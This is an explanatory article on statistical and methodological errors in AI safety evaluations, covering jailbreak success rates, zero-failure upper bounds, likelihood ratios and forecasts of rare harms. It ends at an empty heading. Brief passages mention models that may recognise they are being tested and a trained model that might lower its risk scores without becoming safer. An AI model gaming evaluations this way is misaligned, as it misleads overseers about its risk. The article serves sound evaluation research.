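# Statistical and methodological errors that make AI safety evaluations look reassuring

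## What AI safety evaluations measure and where errors enter

An AI safety evaluation estimates how likely an AI model is to cause harm or to help someone cause it. Developers run these tests before releasing a model and publish the results in a report called a system card. Government institutes and private firms also run their own tests. Most of the models tested are large language models, which respond in writing to a written request (a prompt), and many can now also act through software tools. Testers cannot try every request users might send, so they have to generalize from a small set of cases to a very large one. Statistics, medicine and the social sciences have long had methods for this, but AI testers use them unevenly. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks, which are standardized test sets that many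 testers reuse, and found that 79% rely mainly or solely on a pass/fail proportion, typically without stating its uncertainty.

### Three kinds of evaluation

A refusal test sends a model unmodified harmful requests and counts how often it complies. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports one with prompts in 16 policy areas and seven languages. Without a system prompt, the standing instructions that a company places before each conversation, the model responded harmlessly to 94.67% of the prompts (±0.73 percentage points). On Anthropic's consumer site, which uses a system prompt, the figure was 99.53% (±0.08).

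In a jailbreak test, someone alters harmful requests to get around the model's refusals. The usual score is the attack success rate, the share of harmful goals for which a tester obtained a response scored as harmful within a stated number of attempts. Some developers publish the refusal rate instead. OpenAI's *path to astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

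A dangerous-capability test measures whether a model can do, or help someone do, a dangerous task such as a cyberattack. In December 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, which describes one such test. OpenAI's models, with their cyber safeguards switched off, had to break into a simulated company network that had no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every run.

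Some dangerous-capability tests, called uplift trials, compare people who have an AI model with people who have only other resources, such as the internet. For example, a tester might give 40 novices a model and a search engine, give another 40 only the search engine, and compare how many in each group finish the same laboratory-planning task. This design suits questions such as whether a model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, which is the question behind Anthropic's lower threshold for chemical and biological risk.

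### One evaluation, stage by stage

Suppose a tester sends a model 500 harmful prompts and observes no harmful response. How reassuring this result should be depends on how the tester chose the prompts, sampled and scored the responses, combined the scores, selected a comparison, and drew a conclusion.

The 500 prompts are a sample from the population of all requests of the relevant kind, such as every harmful request that users will send while the model is in service. The tester wants to know the harm rate, which is the true probability that the model gives a harmful response to a request drawn from that population. The observed result, 0 out of 500, is an estimate of that rate. The US standards agency NIST makes the same distinction for benchmarks in general, using "benchmark accuracy" for performance on a fixed set of questions and "generalized accuracy" for performance across the wider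 population of similar questions.

The main error at this stage is an unrepresentative sample, which can have a large effect. On suicide and self-harm, Anthropic's model without a system prompt responded harmlessly to 99.30% of risky single messages, but it behaved appropriately throughout only 60% (±14) of longer simulated conversations on the same subject. The second test is also stricter, because one lapse fails the whole conversation, so prompt choice does not explain the whole gap. Still, a tester who ran only the first test would have reported almost no harmful responses.

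Errors can also enter when testers collect the model's responses. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can draw a refusal on one try and compliance on the next. Testers who collect only one response per prompt can therefore miss harm that a persistent user would find. Results also depend on the model's settings. In Anthropic's refusal test, 5.33% of responses were harmful without the system prompt and 0.47% with it, so testing one configuration does not show how the model behaves in the other. Capability tests can also understate what a model can do if testers use too little prompting, time, tooling or fine-tuning to draw it out, a problem called weak elicitation.

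Then a judge, which may be a person, a rule or another AI model, decides whether each response counts as harmful. If the judge overlooks harmful responses, a set of 500 responses all judged harmless may still contain harmful ones.

To combine the verdicts into one number, the tester has to choose a unit, such as the prompt or the response. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives an example from Anthropic's report on the older model Claude 2. Testers drew five responses to each of 328 prompts, 1,640 responses in all, and reported that the model had failed on four prompts, or 1.2% of them. Users receive individual responses, but readers cannot calculate the share of harmful responses from the published figures.

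An average across topics also weights each topic by how many prompts the tester happened to write for it. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the share of requests a model does not refuse by how common such requests are in real use. They apply this to an older Claude model that refused 97.8% of self-harm requests and 84.8% of sexual ones. Multiplying their inputs gives about one unrefused request in 90,000 queries for self-harm and one in 110 for sexual content. (The paper's figure for sexual content is lower, but it does not follow from the paper's own inputs.) The rate of unrefused requests is therefore roughly 800 times higher for sexual content than for self-harm in real use, compared with seven times higher on the benchmark.

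Whatever the unit, the estimate needs a confidence interval, which is a range calculated so that, if the test were repeated many times, a stated share of the ranges, usually 95%, would contain the true value. Small tests give wide intervals. AISI reported that the model Claude Mythos Preview completed the full 32-step attack on an earlier simulated network in 3 of 10 attempts, and the exact 95% interval for that success rate runs from about 7% to 65%. If a test finds 0 harmful responses in 500, the 95% upper limit on the harm rate is about 0.6%, provided the prompts are independent and representative.

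The tester then compares the new model, which gave no harmful responses, with the previous one, which gave 5 on the same number of prompts. The null hypothesis is that the two models have the same harm rate. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true. If the models are equally harmful, each of the five harmful responses was about as likely to come from either model, so the chance that all five came from the older one is about (1/2)⁵, or 3%. Counting the opposite extreme, with all five from the newer model, doubles this to 6%. By a common convention, a result is "statistically significant" when the p-value is below 5%, so whether this result is significant depends on which calculation the tester chose.

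A statistical test can produce a false positive, which is a declared difference that does not exist, or a false negative, which is a real difference that the test misses. Testers also use these terms for a judge's mistakes about single responses. Power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Kaur calculates that 520 prompts, the size of the widely used set AdvBench, give 22.6% power to detect a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. Reaching 80% power takes about 3,679 prompts per model.

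A test with low power can miss deterioration as easily as improvement, and in risk testing, missing a deterioration is usually the more serious mistake. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a worse score on hateful content, in a test with images, as "not statistically significant". This result is consistent with either no deterioration or one too small for the test to confirm, and readers need to know the test's power to judge between the two.

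The last stage is the conclusion, where the usual error is to claim more than the test covered. OpenAI planted decoy targets in a set of very hard hacking problems, and GPT-6 Astra never attacked them. The system card warns that this result does not show the model would respect every boundary in real settings, because the test covered two planted services under unusual conditions. A score may also not reflect behavior outside the test if information about the test has reached the model or its training (leakage), or if the model can tell it is being tested.

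### Random error and bias

Random error, the gap between estimate and truth that comes from chance in sampling, shrinks as the tester collects more data. For a true rate p and n independent prompts, its typical size, the standard error, is √(p(1−p)/n). At a harm rate of 1%, that is 0.44 percentage points with 500 prompts and 0.044 with 50,000, so a hundred times the data cuts the error tenfold. AISI has released a tool, optstop, that allocates computing time by continuing an evaluation where uncertainty is high and stopping it where the estimates are precise or stable enough.

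Bias is a gap between the estimate and the true value that more data does not close. For example, a hypothetical model might comply with 20% of the harmful requests that users spread over several messages and refuse all other harmful requests. If a tenth of harmful requests arrive in that form, the model's harm rate is 2%. A tester who uses only single-message prompts will observe no harm, whether they run 500 prompts or five million. With five million, the calculated upper limit on the harm rate will be below one in a million, even though the true rate is still 2%. Kaur argues that, as a matter of logic, a clean test result places no upper limit on harm in real use without some assumption linking the test prompts to that use.

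Confidence intervals and p-values describe random error only. A tight interval in a system card indicates that the tester collected plenty of data, but not whether the prompts, settings and judge were appropriate.

### When two attack success rates can be compared

Bias does the most damage when attack success rates are compared, which is one of their main uses. A developer might show that a new model has a lower rate than the old one, or a researcher might show that a new attack has a higher rate than its rivals. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that the published rates often do not support such conclusions. The paper, which a Microsoft team released in January 2026, gives two conditions that are together sufficient for a meaningful comparison.

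If 65% of patients in a drug trial survive three years on a new treatment, against 40% on the standard one, doctors use those percentages to estimate survival in the wider population of patients. An attack success rate likewise estimates a probability, and a tester has to define that probability before anyone can judge the estimate. The definition needs a criterion for what counts as harmful, a distribution of harmful goals, the conditions under which the attacker works, and a rule for turning several attempts at one goal into a single success or failure.

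The first condition, which Chouldechova and colleagues call conceptual coherence, is that the two target quantities must be comparable. Comparing two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another would violate it. They find the same problem in a 2023 jailbreaking study by Huang and colleagues, which reported a success rate of 0.89 for its own method and 0.31 for a rival. The new method drew 392 responses to each harmful request and succeeded if the one picked as most harmful was indeed harmful. The rival method drew only one response per request. A request that produces harm once in a hundred tries will do so at least once in 392 tries with probability 0.98, so the two success rates could differ widely even if the methods were equally effective.

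The second condition is measurement validity, which means that each rate must measure its target. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 supposedly harmful prompts from another large jailbreak study, on which models had been counted as failing 31% to 52% of the time with no jailbreak. One prompt was a request for tips on using adult dating apps. The researchers considered compliance a clear violation of OpenAI's policy for one of the ten prompts about political activities, clearly not a violation for two, and borderline for seven. A judge that errs more often on one model's responses than on another's also breaks this condition, even when both models receive identical prompts.

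The same questions apply to current developer figures. OpenAI writes that it expected older models to score lower on its fixed set of jailbreak prompts, because attacker models had designed those prompts to beat earlier models. If the same is true of the cybersecurity tests behind the 91.5% and 59% figures, the gap between them reflects both the new model's greater robustness and the use of attacks designed to beat its predecessors. This problem has less effect on OpenAI's separate test, in which attackers adapt to the model they face, and GPT-6 Astra improved on that test too.

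None of this applies to a tester who only wants to show that a failure is possible, because one harmful response proves it without an estimated rate, as Chouldechova and colleagues note. Kaur accepts their criticisms but rejects the conclusion, which some readers have drawn, that safety benchmarks are nearly worthless. A few hundred independent prompts are informative about harms that occur in about 1% of responses.

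### Which way an error pushes

An error is reassuring when it makes a model look less dangerous than it is. In refusal and jailbreak tests, this happens when the tester misses compliance because the prompts were too easy, the attempts too few or the judge too lenient. In capability tests, it happens when the tester misses a capability, which refusals alone can cause. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the testing firm Vals AI published one set of scores for Claude Fable 5 that counted every refusal as a failure, and that the model refused nearly all questions on biology and cybersecurity. If such a score were read as a measure of ability, the model would appear to know almost no biology. AISI avoids this problem by switching the safeguards off, but its results therefore do not describe the public version of the model.

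Evaluations can also over-count harm and make a model look less safe than it is, as the dating-app prompt does for every model that answers it. Anthropic says it deliberately grades its refusal test conservatively, and that many of the responses it flagged actively discouraged drug use but included procedural detail. OpenAI builds its main refusal test from cases that its existing models handled badly, and cautions that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic.

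Over-counting can still make results look reassuring when two models are compared. If a judge wrongly flags the old model's responses more often than the new one's, both models look worse than they are, but the improvement looks larger than it is.

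## What zero observed failures can show about rare harms

Finding no failures in a test is strong evidence against common harms but weak evidence against rare ones. Testers can calculate roughly where the evidence becomes weak using only the number of prompts and the harm rate they want to rule out.

### The upper bound after a clean result

If a model responds harmfully to a randomly drawn request with probability p, the chance of seeing no harmful responses in n independent draws is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a model that responds harmfully to 1 request in 100 has a 0.5% chance of showing no failures, while a model that does so for 1 in 1,000 has a 59.4% chance.

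To get an upper bound, the tester reverses this calculation to find the harm rate p at which a clean result would be only 5% likely. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n for large n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With zero harmful responses to 520 prompts, the 95% upper bound is therefore 0.57%, or about 1 in 174. With zero in 2,100, the size of the largest test set that Kaur reviewed, it is 0.14%, or about 1 in 701.

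The bound means that any model with a harm rate above 1 in 174 would have produced at least one harmful response in at least 95% of such tests. It is not an estimate of the harm rate, which may be far lower or even zero, and it does not mean that this particular model has a 95% chance of being below 1 in 174. Ten times as many prompts would make the bound ten times lower, whereas a standard error would shrink only about threefold.

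Doctors know 3/n as the rule of three, which goes back to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* One of its examples, revisited in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2002), was a contrast agent for medical imaging that had caused no adverse reactions in 167 patients. The rule gives an upper bound of 1.8%, so the agent could still have been harming as many as 1 patient in 56. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) gave the same reminder to surgeons who reported no deaths or complications. They give the rule for samples of more than 30. In smaller samples it is too pessimistic. After 10 trials with no failures, it gives 30%, while the exact bound is 26%.

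### Intervals for a count of zero

The usual confidence interval for a proportion fails when the count is zero. It assumes that results from repeated tests would follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve, and it extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the observed rate p̂, giving p̂ ± 1.96√(p̂(1−p̂)/n). When p̂ is zero, the standard error is also zero, and the interval runs from 0 to 0. Taken literally, twenty harmless responses would prove a model perfectly safe. The bootstrap, which builds an interval by resampling the observed data, fails too, because resampling 520 harmless responses can only produce more harmless responses. *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (1997) describes the same problem in medical statistics, noting that the common approximate methods cannot handle a count of zero and that clinical studies often left the interval out.

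Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured how badly the normal approximation performs in small tests. The central limit theorem (CLT) justifies this approximation for large samples. They simulated tests of 3 to 100 questions with known true success rates and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true rate. At 100 questions, the nominal 95% intervals based on the normal approximation contained it only 92.5% of the time.

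That shortfall looks mild because the simulation drew true rates evenly from 0 to 1, so few were close to zero. The interval performs much worse for rare harms. If the true harm rate is 1 in 1,000 and the tester uses 520 prompts, 59.4% of tests will find no failures. In those tests the interval is 0 to 0, which excludes the true rate, so the "95%" interval can contain the true rate at most 41% of the time.

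Bowyer and colleagues recommend two replacements. One is the Wilson interval, which uses the standard error that would apply at each candidate rate and not the one at the observed rate. The other is a Bayesian interval, which starts from a prior (a statement of how plausible each rate was before the test) and updates it with the data. They consider a third option, the exact or Clopper-Pearson interval, somewhat too wide in general. For 0 harmful responses in 520, all three nearly agree:

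| Method | 95% interval for the harm rate |
|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 0% to 0% |
| Wilson | 0% to 0.73% |
| Exact (Clopper-Pearson) | 0% to 0.71% |
| Bayesian, all rates equally plausible beforehand | 0.005% to 0.71% |

These upper limits are higher than the 0.57% from the rule of three because a two-sided interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, while the rule allows a 5% chance at the upper end only. Either convention is sound, but a developer comparing two models should use the same one for both.

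Bayesian intervals depend noticeably on the prior when no events are observed. If all rates are equally plausible beforehand, the one-sided 95% upper limit after 520 clean responses is 0.57%. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice for testers who want to assume little, favors rates near 0 and 1 and gives about 0.37%. Because of such conflicts, *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* concludes that analysts should put their real knowledge into the prior and report the whole resulting distribution. It also warns that a deliberately cautious upper bound can mislead when someone later uses it as the best estimate. For AI tests, real knowledge about a new model's harm rate is hard to find, and a developer has an interest in an optimistic prior.

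### How far a clean result should change beliefs

Kaur uses a likelihood ratio to measure how much more confident a tester should be that a model is safe, which an upper bound does not measure. The ratio is the probability of the result if the model is dangerous divided by its probability if the model is acceptable. Multiplying the odds of danger before the test by this ratio gives the odds after it, so a ratio of 1 means the result was no evidence either way.

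In Kaur's main example, the dangerous model has harm rate p and the acceptable model has half that rate, because a 50% reduction is the improvement that safety reports most commonly claim. For a clean result on n prompts, the likelihood ratio is

[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]ⁿ.

Suppose a dangerous model responds harmfully to 1 in 1,000 prompts and a safer model does so half as often. Zero failures in 520 prompts are then 0.77 times as likely from the dangerous model as from the safer one, so a tester who began with a 50% belief that the model was dangerous should end at about 44%. This evidence is weak partly because the two rates are close together, but even if the alternative is a model that never responds harmfully, the ratio is 0.594 and belief falls only to 37%. If the dangerous rate is instead 1 in 100 and the safer model's rate is again half that, the ratio is 0.073 and belief falls to 7%.

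Turning the formula around gives the number of prompts needed for a chosen ratio τ, which is ln τ / ln[(1 − p)/(1 − p/2)]. For small p this is roughly 2 ln(1/τ)/p, so a harm ten times rarer needs ten times as many prompts. Kaur's results, with one row for a related standard, are:

| What the tester wants from a clean result | Harm rate 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
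| Odds of danger fall by half | 138 prompts | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| A model with this harm rate passes less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Odds of danger fall tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Odds of danger fall a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

How far the odds that a model is dangerous should fall before its release depends on how harmful a mistake would be. A regulator who starts from even odds, and considers releasing a dangerous model a hundred times as bad as delaying a safe one, should release the model only if those odds have fallen at least a hundredfold.

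The row about passing less than 5% of the time concerns what Kaur calls false certification, in which a model with an unacceptable harm rate produces a clean result. At a harm rate of 1 in 1,000, the probability of false certification is 73.1% for the 313 prompts of StrongREJECT (another public set of harmful requests), 59.4% for AdvBench and 12.2% for a test of 2,100 prompts. These are the chances that a dangerous model passes; the chance that a model which passed is dangerous also depends on how common dangerous models are.

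#### Where present benchmarks are large enough

By the standards in the table's first column, existing tests are generally large enough to detect a harm that occurs in about 1% of responses. AdvBench's 520 prompts meet every standard except the hundredfold one, which 2,100 prompts would meet. Seven of the eight test suites in Kaur's review have at least the 299 prompts needed to keep the false certification rate below 5%. The eighth has 250, and a model with a 1% harm rate would pass it only 8.1% of the time.

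Harm rates of this size do occur in current models. In the Anthropic refusal test described earlier, 5.33% of responses were harmful without a system prompt. At that rate, 55 independent prompts would have less than a 5% chance of producing no harmful responses. With the system prompt, the rate was 0.47%, and reaching the same threshold would take 636 prompts. A developer who runs several hundred varied prompts on such a category and sees no harm has learned something substantial about it, and it is wrong to dismiss the result on the grounds that "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence."

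Bounding one model's harm rate also takes fewer prompts than comparing two models. At a 1% harm rate, 299 prompts are enough to set the bound, while the comparison needs the roughly 3,679 per model mentioned earlier. A benchmark can therefore be large enough to show that a new model's harm rate is low but too small to show that the model has improved.

Testing for rare harms soon requires an impractical number of prompts. Kaur assumes that a tester could feasibly run at most 100,000. Even with that many, seeing no failures cannot halve the odds of danger if the harm rate is below about 1 in 72,000. Kaur does not claim that any particular harm, such as help with biological weapons, is that rare, because nobody has measured the rates well. For any harms that are, Kaur recommends relying on other kinds of evidence instead of asking for larger benchmarks.

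#### When one failure outweighs a clean result

Kaur also compares a clean result with a test in which exactly one of 520 responses is harmful. The likelihood ratio is then 2 × [(1 − p)/(1 − p/2)]⁵¹⁹. The dangerous model is twice as likely to give the one harmful response, but less likely to give the 519 harmless ones. Converted from Kaur's figures, the effects on the odds of danger are:

| Harm rate of the dangerous model | Clean result | One harmful response |
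|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | divides odds by 13.7 | divides odds by 6.8 |
| 1 in 200 | divides by 3.7 | divides by 1.8 |
| 1 in 1,000 | divides by 1.30 | multiplies by 1.54 |
| 1 in 10,000 | divides by 1.03 | multiplies by 1.95 |
| 1 in 100,000 | divides by 1.003 | multiplies by 1.99 |

A clean result and a single failure carry equal weight at a harm rate of about 1 in 750. For rarer harms, the failure is stronger evidence. In the last row, it almost doubles the odds, while a clean result leaves them practically unchanged. For more common harms, Kaur correctly finds that the clean result is stronger evidence, but above a harm rate of about 1 in 375, a single failure is also reassuring because the dangerous model should have produced more of them (about five, at 1 in 100). A clean result outweighs a failure that points the other way only at harm rates between about 1 in 750 and 1 in 375. With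 a larger test, the two results carry equal weight at a lower harm rate, about 1 in 144,000 for 100,000 prompts.

#### What the calculation assumes

These figures all assume that the prompts are independent draws, but many benchmark prompts are variations on a few templates. This correlation makes a dangerous model more likely to pass, so the true upper bound is higher than 3/n. The harm rates are also assumptions, which Kaur calls "defensible rather than authoritative", although the findings of adequacy at 1 in 100 and inadequacy at 1 in 10,000 hold across the plausible range. They depend on the judge too, because a stricter judge counts more responses as harmful, which can make a rare category common enough to test.

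The same formula offers a way to avoid very large benchmarks. Suppose an expert attacker who adapts to the model's responses would break a dangerous model 90% of the time and an acceptable one 10% of the time. If one such campaign fails, the odds that the model is dangerous fall ninefold. At a harm rate of 1 in 1,000, the same reduction would take about 4,400 fixed prompts. A failed campaign is much weaker evidence if the attacker would break acceptable models 85% of the time, because failure is then almost as unlikely with an acceptable model as with a dangerous one. These percentages are Kaur's illustrations. A real tester would have to measure the success rate against dangerous models on a positive control, a model known to be dangerous, and would have to count the whole campaign as one trial, however many prompts it contained.

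### The same limit in software engineering

Software engineers worked through this problem decades before language models. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered requirements such as fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours in civil aircraft. They asked what engineers may conclude if a program runs for t₀ hours without failing. If failures arrive at a constant unknown rate and the engineers have no prior information about it, the probability that the program survives another t hours is

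t₀ / (t₀ + t).

Setting t equal to t₀ gives one half, so a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000. For an even chance of a billion failure-free hours, engineers would first have to observe a billion, which would take one machine 114,000 years. Almost the same formula applies to prompts. If every harm rate was considered equally likely before testing, a model that has given 520 harmless responses has a 50% chance of giving 520 more and a 5% chance of giving 10,000 more.

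Strong prior evidence could make up for limited testing, but Littlewood and Strigini found that it would have to supply nearly all the confidence. In one of their examples, engineers want to show a median time to failure of a million hours but will test for only a thousand. They can reach that conclusion only if they more or less believed it before testing. Littlewood and Strigini then examined whether a good development process, redundant versions of the program and mathematical proof could justify such a belief. They found that each adds some confidence, but that all three together still fall well short.

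When engineers fix a fault found in testing, the fix may introduce a new one, so they need a new period without failure before they can trust the program as much as before. The same applies when a developer retrains a model after a failed safety test, because clean results from the earlier version are only indirect evidence about the new one.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability… – 20 years on* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini judged that their basic message still held, although cheaper computers had made much longer simulated tests possible. With longer tests, the doubt shifts to whether the simulation and the program that checks each output are trustworthy. They also objected to readers who credited them with a fixed limit on what testing can show, since the limit depends on the system and on how much testing someone will pay for. Kaur's ceiling of 100,000 prompts isn't fixed either,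 and an AI developer with automated tests could exceed it. A developer who ran ten million prompts would depend heavily on the automated judge that checks the outputs.

### From a harm rate to a number of harms

Whether a harm rate is tolerable depends on how many relevant requests the model receives, because the expected number of harmful responses is the rate multiplied by the number of those requests. Suppose users send a model a billion requests a day, and a million of them belong to the category the test covered. At a harm rate of one in a million, the model gives one harmful response a day on average. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses this calculation to argue for measuring rare harms. At that rate, the chance of at least one harmful response is 63% on a given day and 99.9% over a week.

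For the same million requests, finding no harmful responses on 520 prompts is compatible with up to about 5,700 harmful responses a day, and finding none on 2,100 prompts is compatible with up to about 1,400. The real number may be zero in both cases. Multiplying by all billion requests would be a mistake, because the tested harm rate applies only to requests like those in the test.

A developer can also start with a tolerable number of harms and calculate how large a test must be. For a deployment of N relevant requests to produce fewer than one expected harm, the harm rate must be below 1/N. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 3N test prompts with no observed harm, three times the number of requests in the deployment. Multiplying the failure rate by the amount of use also makes aviation's strict target look less extreme. Littlewood and Strigini explain that one failure per billion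 hours still means about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

Using realistic prompts does not remove this limit. OpenAI's deployment simulation method estimates how often a model misbehaves in conversations like those of real users. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, point out that it too loses resolution when the behavior is rare enough. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, give the example of a model that is likely to comply with a harmful request for one prompt in a hundred million. A test of a million prompts would probably contain no such prompt, but a deployment of ten billion would contain about a hundred.

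### Forecasting from the riskiest prompts

A count of harmful responses records whether the model failed, but not how likely each prompt was to make it fail. Of two prompts that the model refused, one might draw a harmful response once in a thousand tries and the other once in a billion. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use these differences to predict failures that have not yet happened. They call the probability that a prompt draws the harmful behavior the prompt's elicitation probability, and they forecast the highest elicitation probability among a much larger number of prompts than they tested.

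To make the forecast, the tester converts each test prompt's elicitation probability p to a score, −ln(−ln p). The tester then plots each of the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, predicts that these points will lie near a straight line under fairly general conditions. The tester fits a line to the points and extends it to rarer prompts.

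Suppose that the riskiest 1 in 100 prompts have elicitation probabilities of at least 10⁻⁸, and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 at least 10⁻⁴. Looking at ten times as many prompts has halved the exponent. If the trend follows a straight line, the exponent keeps halving, so the probability rises to 10⁻² for the riskiest 1 in 10,000 and 10⁻¹ for the riskiest 1 in 100,000. A developer whose 1,000 test prompts all seemed safe could therefore predict that a deployment of 100,000 prompts would include one that elicits the harmful behavior one time in ten.

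#### Design and forecast errors

Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, had a version of Claude without the usual refusals write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100, 500 or 1,000 of the prompts as the test and between 10,000 and 90,000 others as the deployment, and did this for four Claude models. In most experiments, they saved computing time by using a single calculation to find the probability that the model would write one fixed harmful sentence, instead of sampling thousands of responses.

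For the riskiest prompt in deployment, the forecast was off by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of using only the highest, was off by 2.4 orders. The new method's forecasts were within one order of magnitude of the truth 72% of the time. If that figure and the 1.7 average describe the same forecasts, the other 28% missed by at least 3.5 orders on average.

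The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the simpler method. It did even better at predicting how often prompts would exceed a given danger level, with an average error of about 0.8 orders of magnitude, versus 3.3 to 4.0 for the simpler one.

A model can give the same dangerous information in many wordings, so one fixed sentence is a poor proxy for harm. The researchers therefore ran a smaller check on Claude 3.5 Haiku, with 10,000 prompts and at least 100 sampled responses to each, and counted any response that contained a key term. Forecasts for the riskiest prompt were off by an average of only 0.17 orders of magnitude, and they were right 75% of the time about whether its elicitation probability would exceed one half.

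The forecast assumes that test and deployment prompts come from the same population, but attackers who adapt to a model can break that assumption. It also depends on only ten data points, so a different random test set can give a noticeably different line. The experiments covered deployments at most a thousand times larger than the test. Jones and colleagues expect the line to extend further, but nobody has checked a forecast across a factor of a million, such as from a thousand test prompts to a billion real ones.

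#### A later test on real users' prompts

Schwarzer and Niekum tried the method on prompts labeled toxic in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. They scored each prompt by the probability that a model's response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast underestimated the worst case for all eleven open models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, which they chose to show a large error, the forecast was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low, although the deployment set was only about eight times as large as the test set.

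The analysis distinguishes possible causes of forecast error. Random variation in the top scores tends to make the forecast too high, which matches the direction of most errors in the original experiments. If the true curve bends away from the straight line, the forecast can be too high or too low. The dangerous case is when the test set happens to lack a rare kind of prompt. The line then describes only the ordinary prompts, so the forecast can be far too low.

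The formula for the chance of a clean result also gives the chance that a test misses a kind of request entirely. If 1 request in 10,000 belongs to some unusual and risky kind, a test of 1,000 prompts contains none of them with probability 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 90%, while a deployment of a million requests contains about 100. Forecasting can work without an observed harmful response, but the tester must have seen every important kind of prompt. Real users' requests are more varied than a set of 100,000 prompts that one model wrote about one substance, which may be why forecasting did worse on real requests.

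The forecast's error also grows when test prompts differ from those in deployment. In an artificial game in which users try to extract a password from a model, Schwarzer and Niekum used only the mildest type of prompt for the test and the other types for deployment. The forecast's squared error rose from 3.08 to 13.83. They also prove that two populations can be almost identical by common statistical measures and still differ by any amount in their worst cases, so a developer cannot justify a forecast by showing that test prompts resemble real ones on average.

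To fix this, they train the model so that its risk scores follow the line more closely. This cut the squared error by a factor of about 60 in the password game and about 3 on the toxic prompts. They recommend checking the trained model with measurements not used in training, since it might learn to lower its scores without becoming safer.

#### Measuring small probabilities directly

Angell and colleagues have improved the inputs to such forecasts by estimating the probability of any harmful response to a prompt, not only of one fixed sentence. They alter a copy of the model so that it misbehaves often, sample responses from the copy, and weight each one by how much less likely the original model was to write it. If the copy is a thousand times as likely as the original to give a certain harmful response, that response counts as a thousandth of a harm. This method, a form of importance sampling,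 matched the results of plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. It requires access to the model's internal workings, so outside testers usually cannot apply it to commercial models.

Angell and colleagues then used these estimates to forecast the worst case among prompts outside the test, and the forecasts were accurate. But the trial was easy. They had a model reword each of 309 harmful requests 25 times, then randomly assigned 30% of the 7,725 results to the test set and 70% to the deployment set. The deployment set was only a little more than twice as large as the test set, and almost every request in it also had reworded versions in the test set. The trial therefore could not detect the problem Schwarzer and Niekum describe, in which some kinds of prompt are missing from the test.

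*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes its estimates as another input to the forecasts. It measures how often random inputs make one particular word the model's most probable output, a much narrower event than a harmful answer.

Eshra and colleagues use a different method, RareTrap, which needs only the model's responses. It reaches a rare behavior in stages. For example, it finds the most severe tenth of responses, then searches near the prompts that produced them for the most severe tenth of those, and so on. Three stages reach a behavior with a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000, and each stage needs only enough prompts to estimate a probability of one tenth. The researchers used as few as 200 prompts to estimate how often models produced extremely long responses.

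Kaur's limit on rare harms applies to independent prompts with pass-or-fail scores, so it does not cover methods like RareTrap. But RareTrap needs a measure of severity that rises gradually toward the harm. Such a measure is simple to define for the length of a response and harder to define for dangerous advice. RareTrap also generates its own prompts, which are artificial strings of words, and Eshra and colleagues caution that the resulting probabilities do not estimate how often the behavior occurs in real use.

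## Testing each prompt once when users can try many times

A language model writes a response one word, or piece of a word, at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next word, and the software normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. Each prompt therefore has some probability of producing a harmful response. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) points out that safety benchmarks typically collect only one response per prompt. That is enough to estimate the average rate of harmful responses, but this rate can be far lower than the chance that a user who keeps trying will get at least one.

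### Temperature and the most likely response

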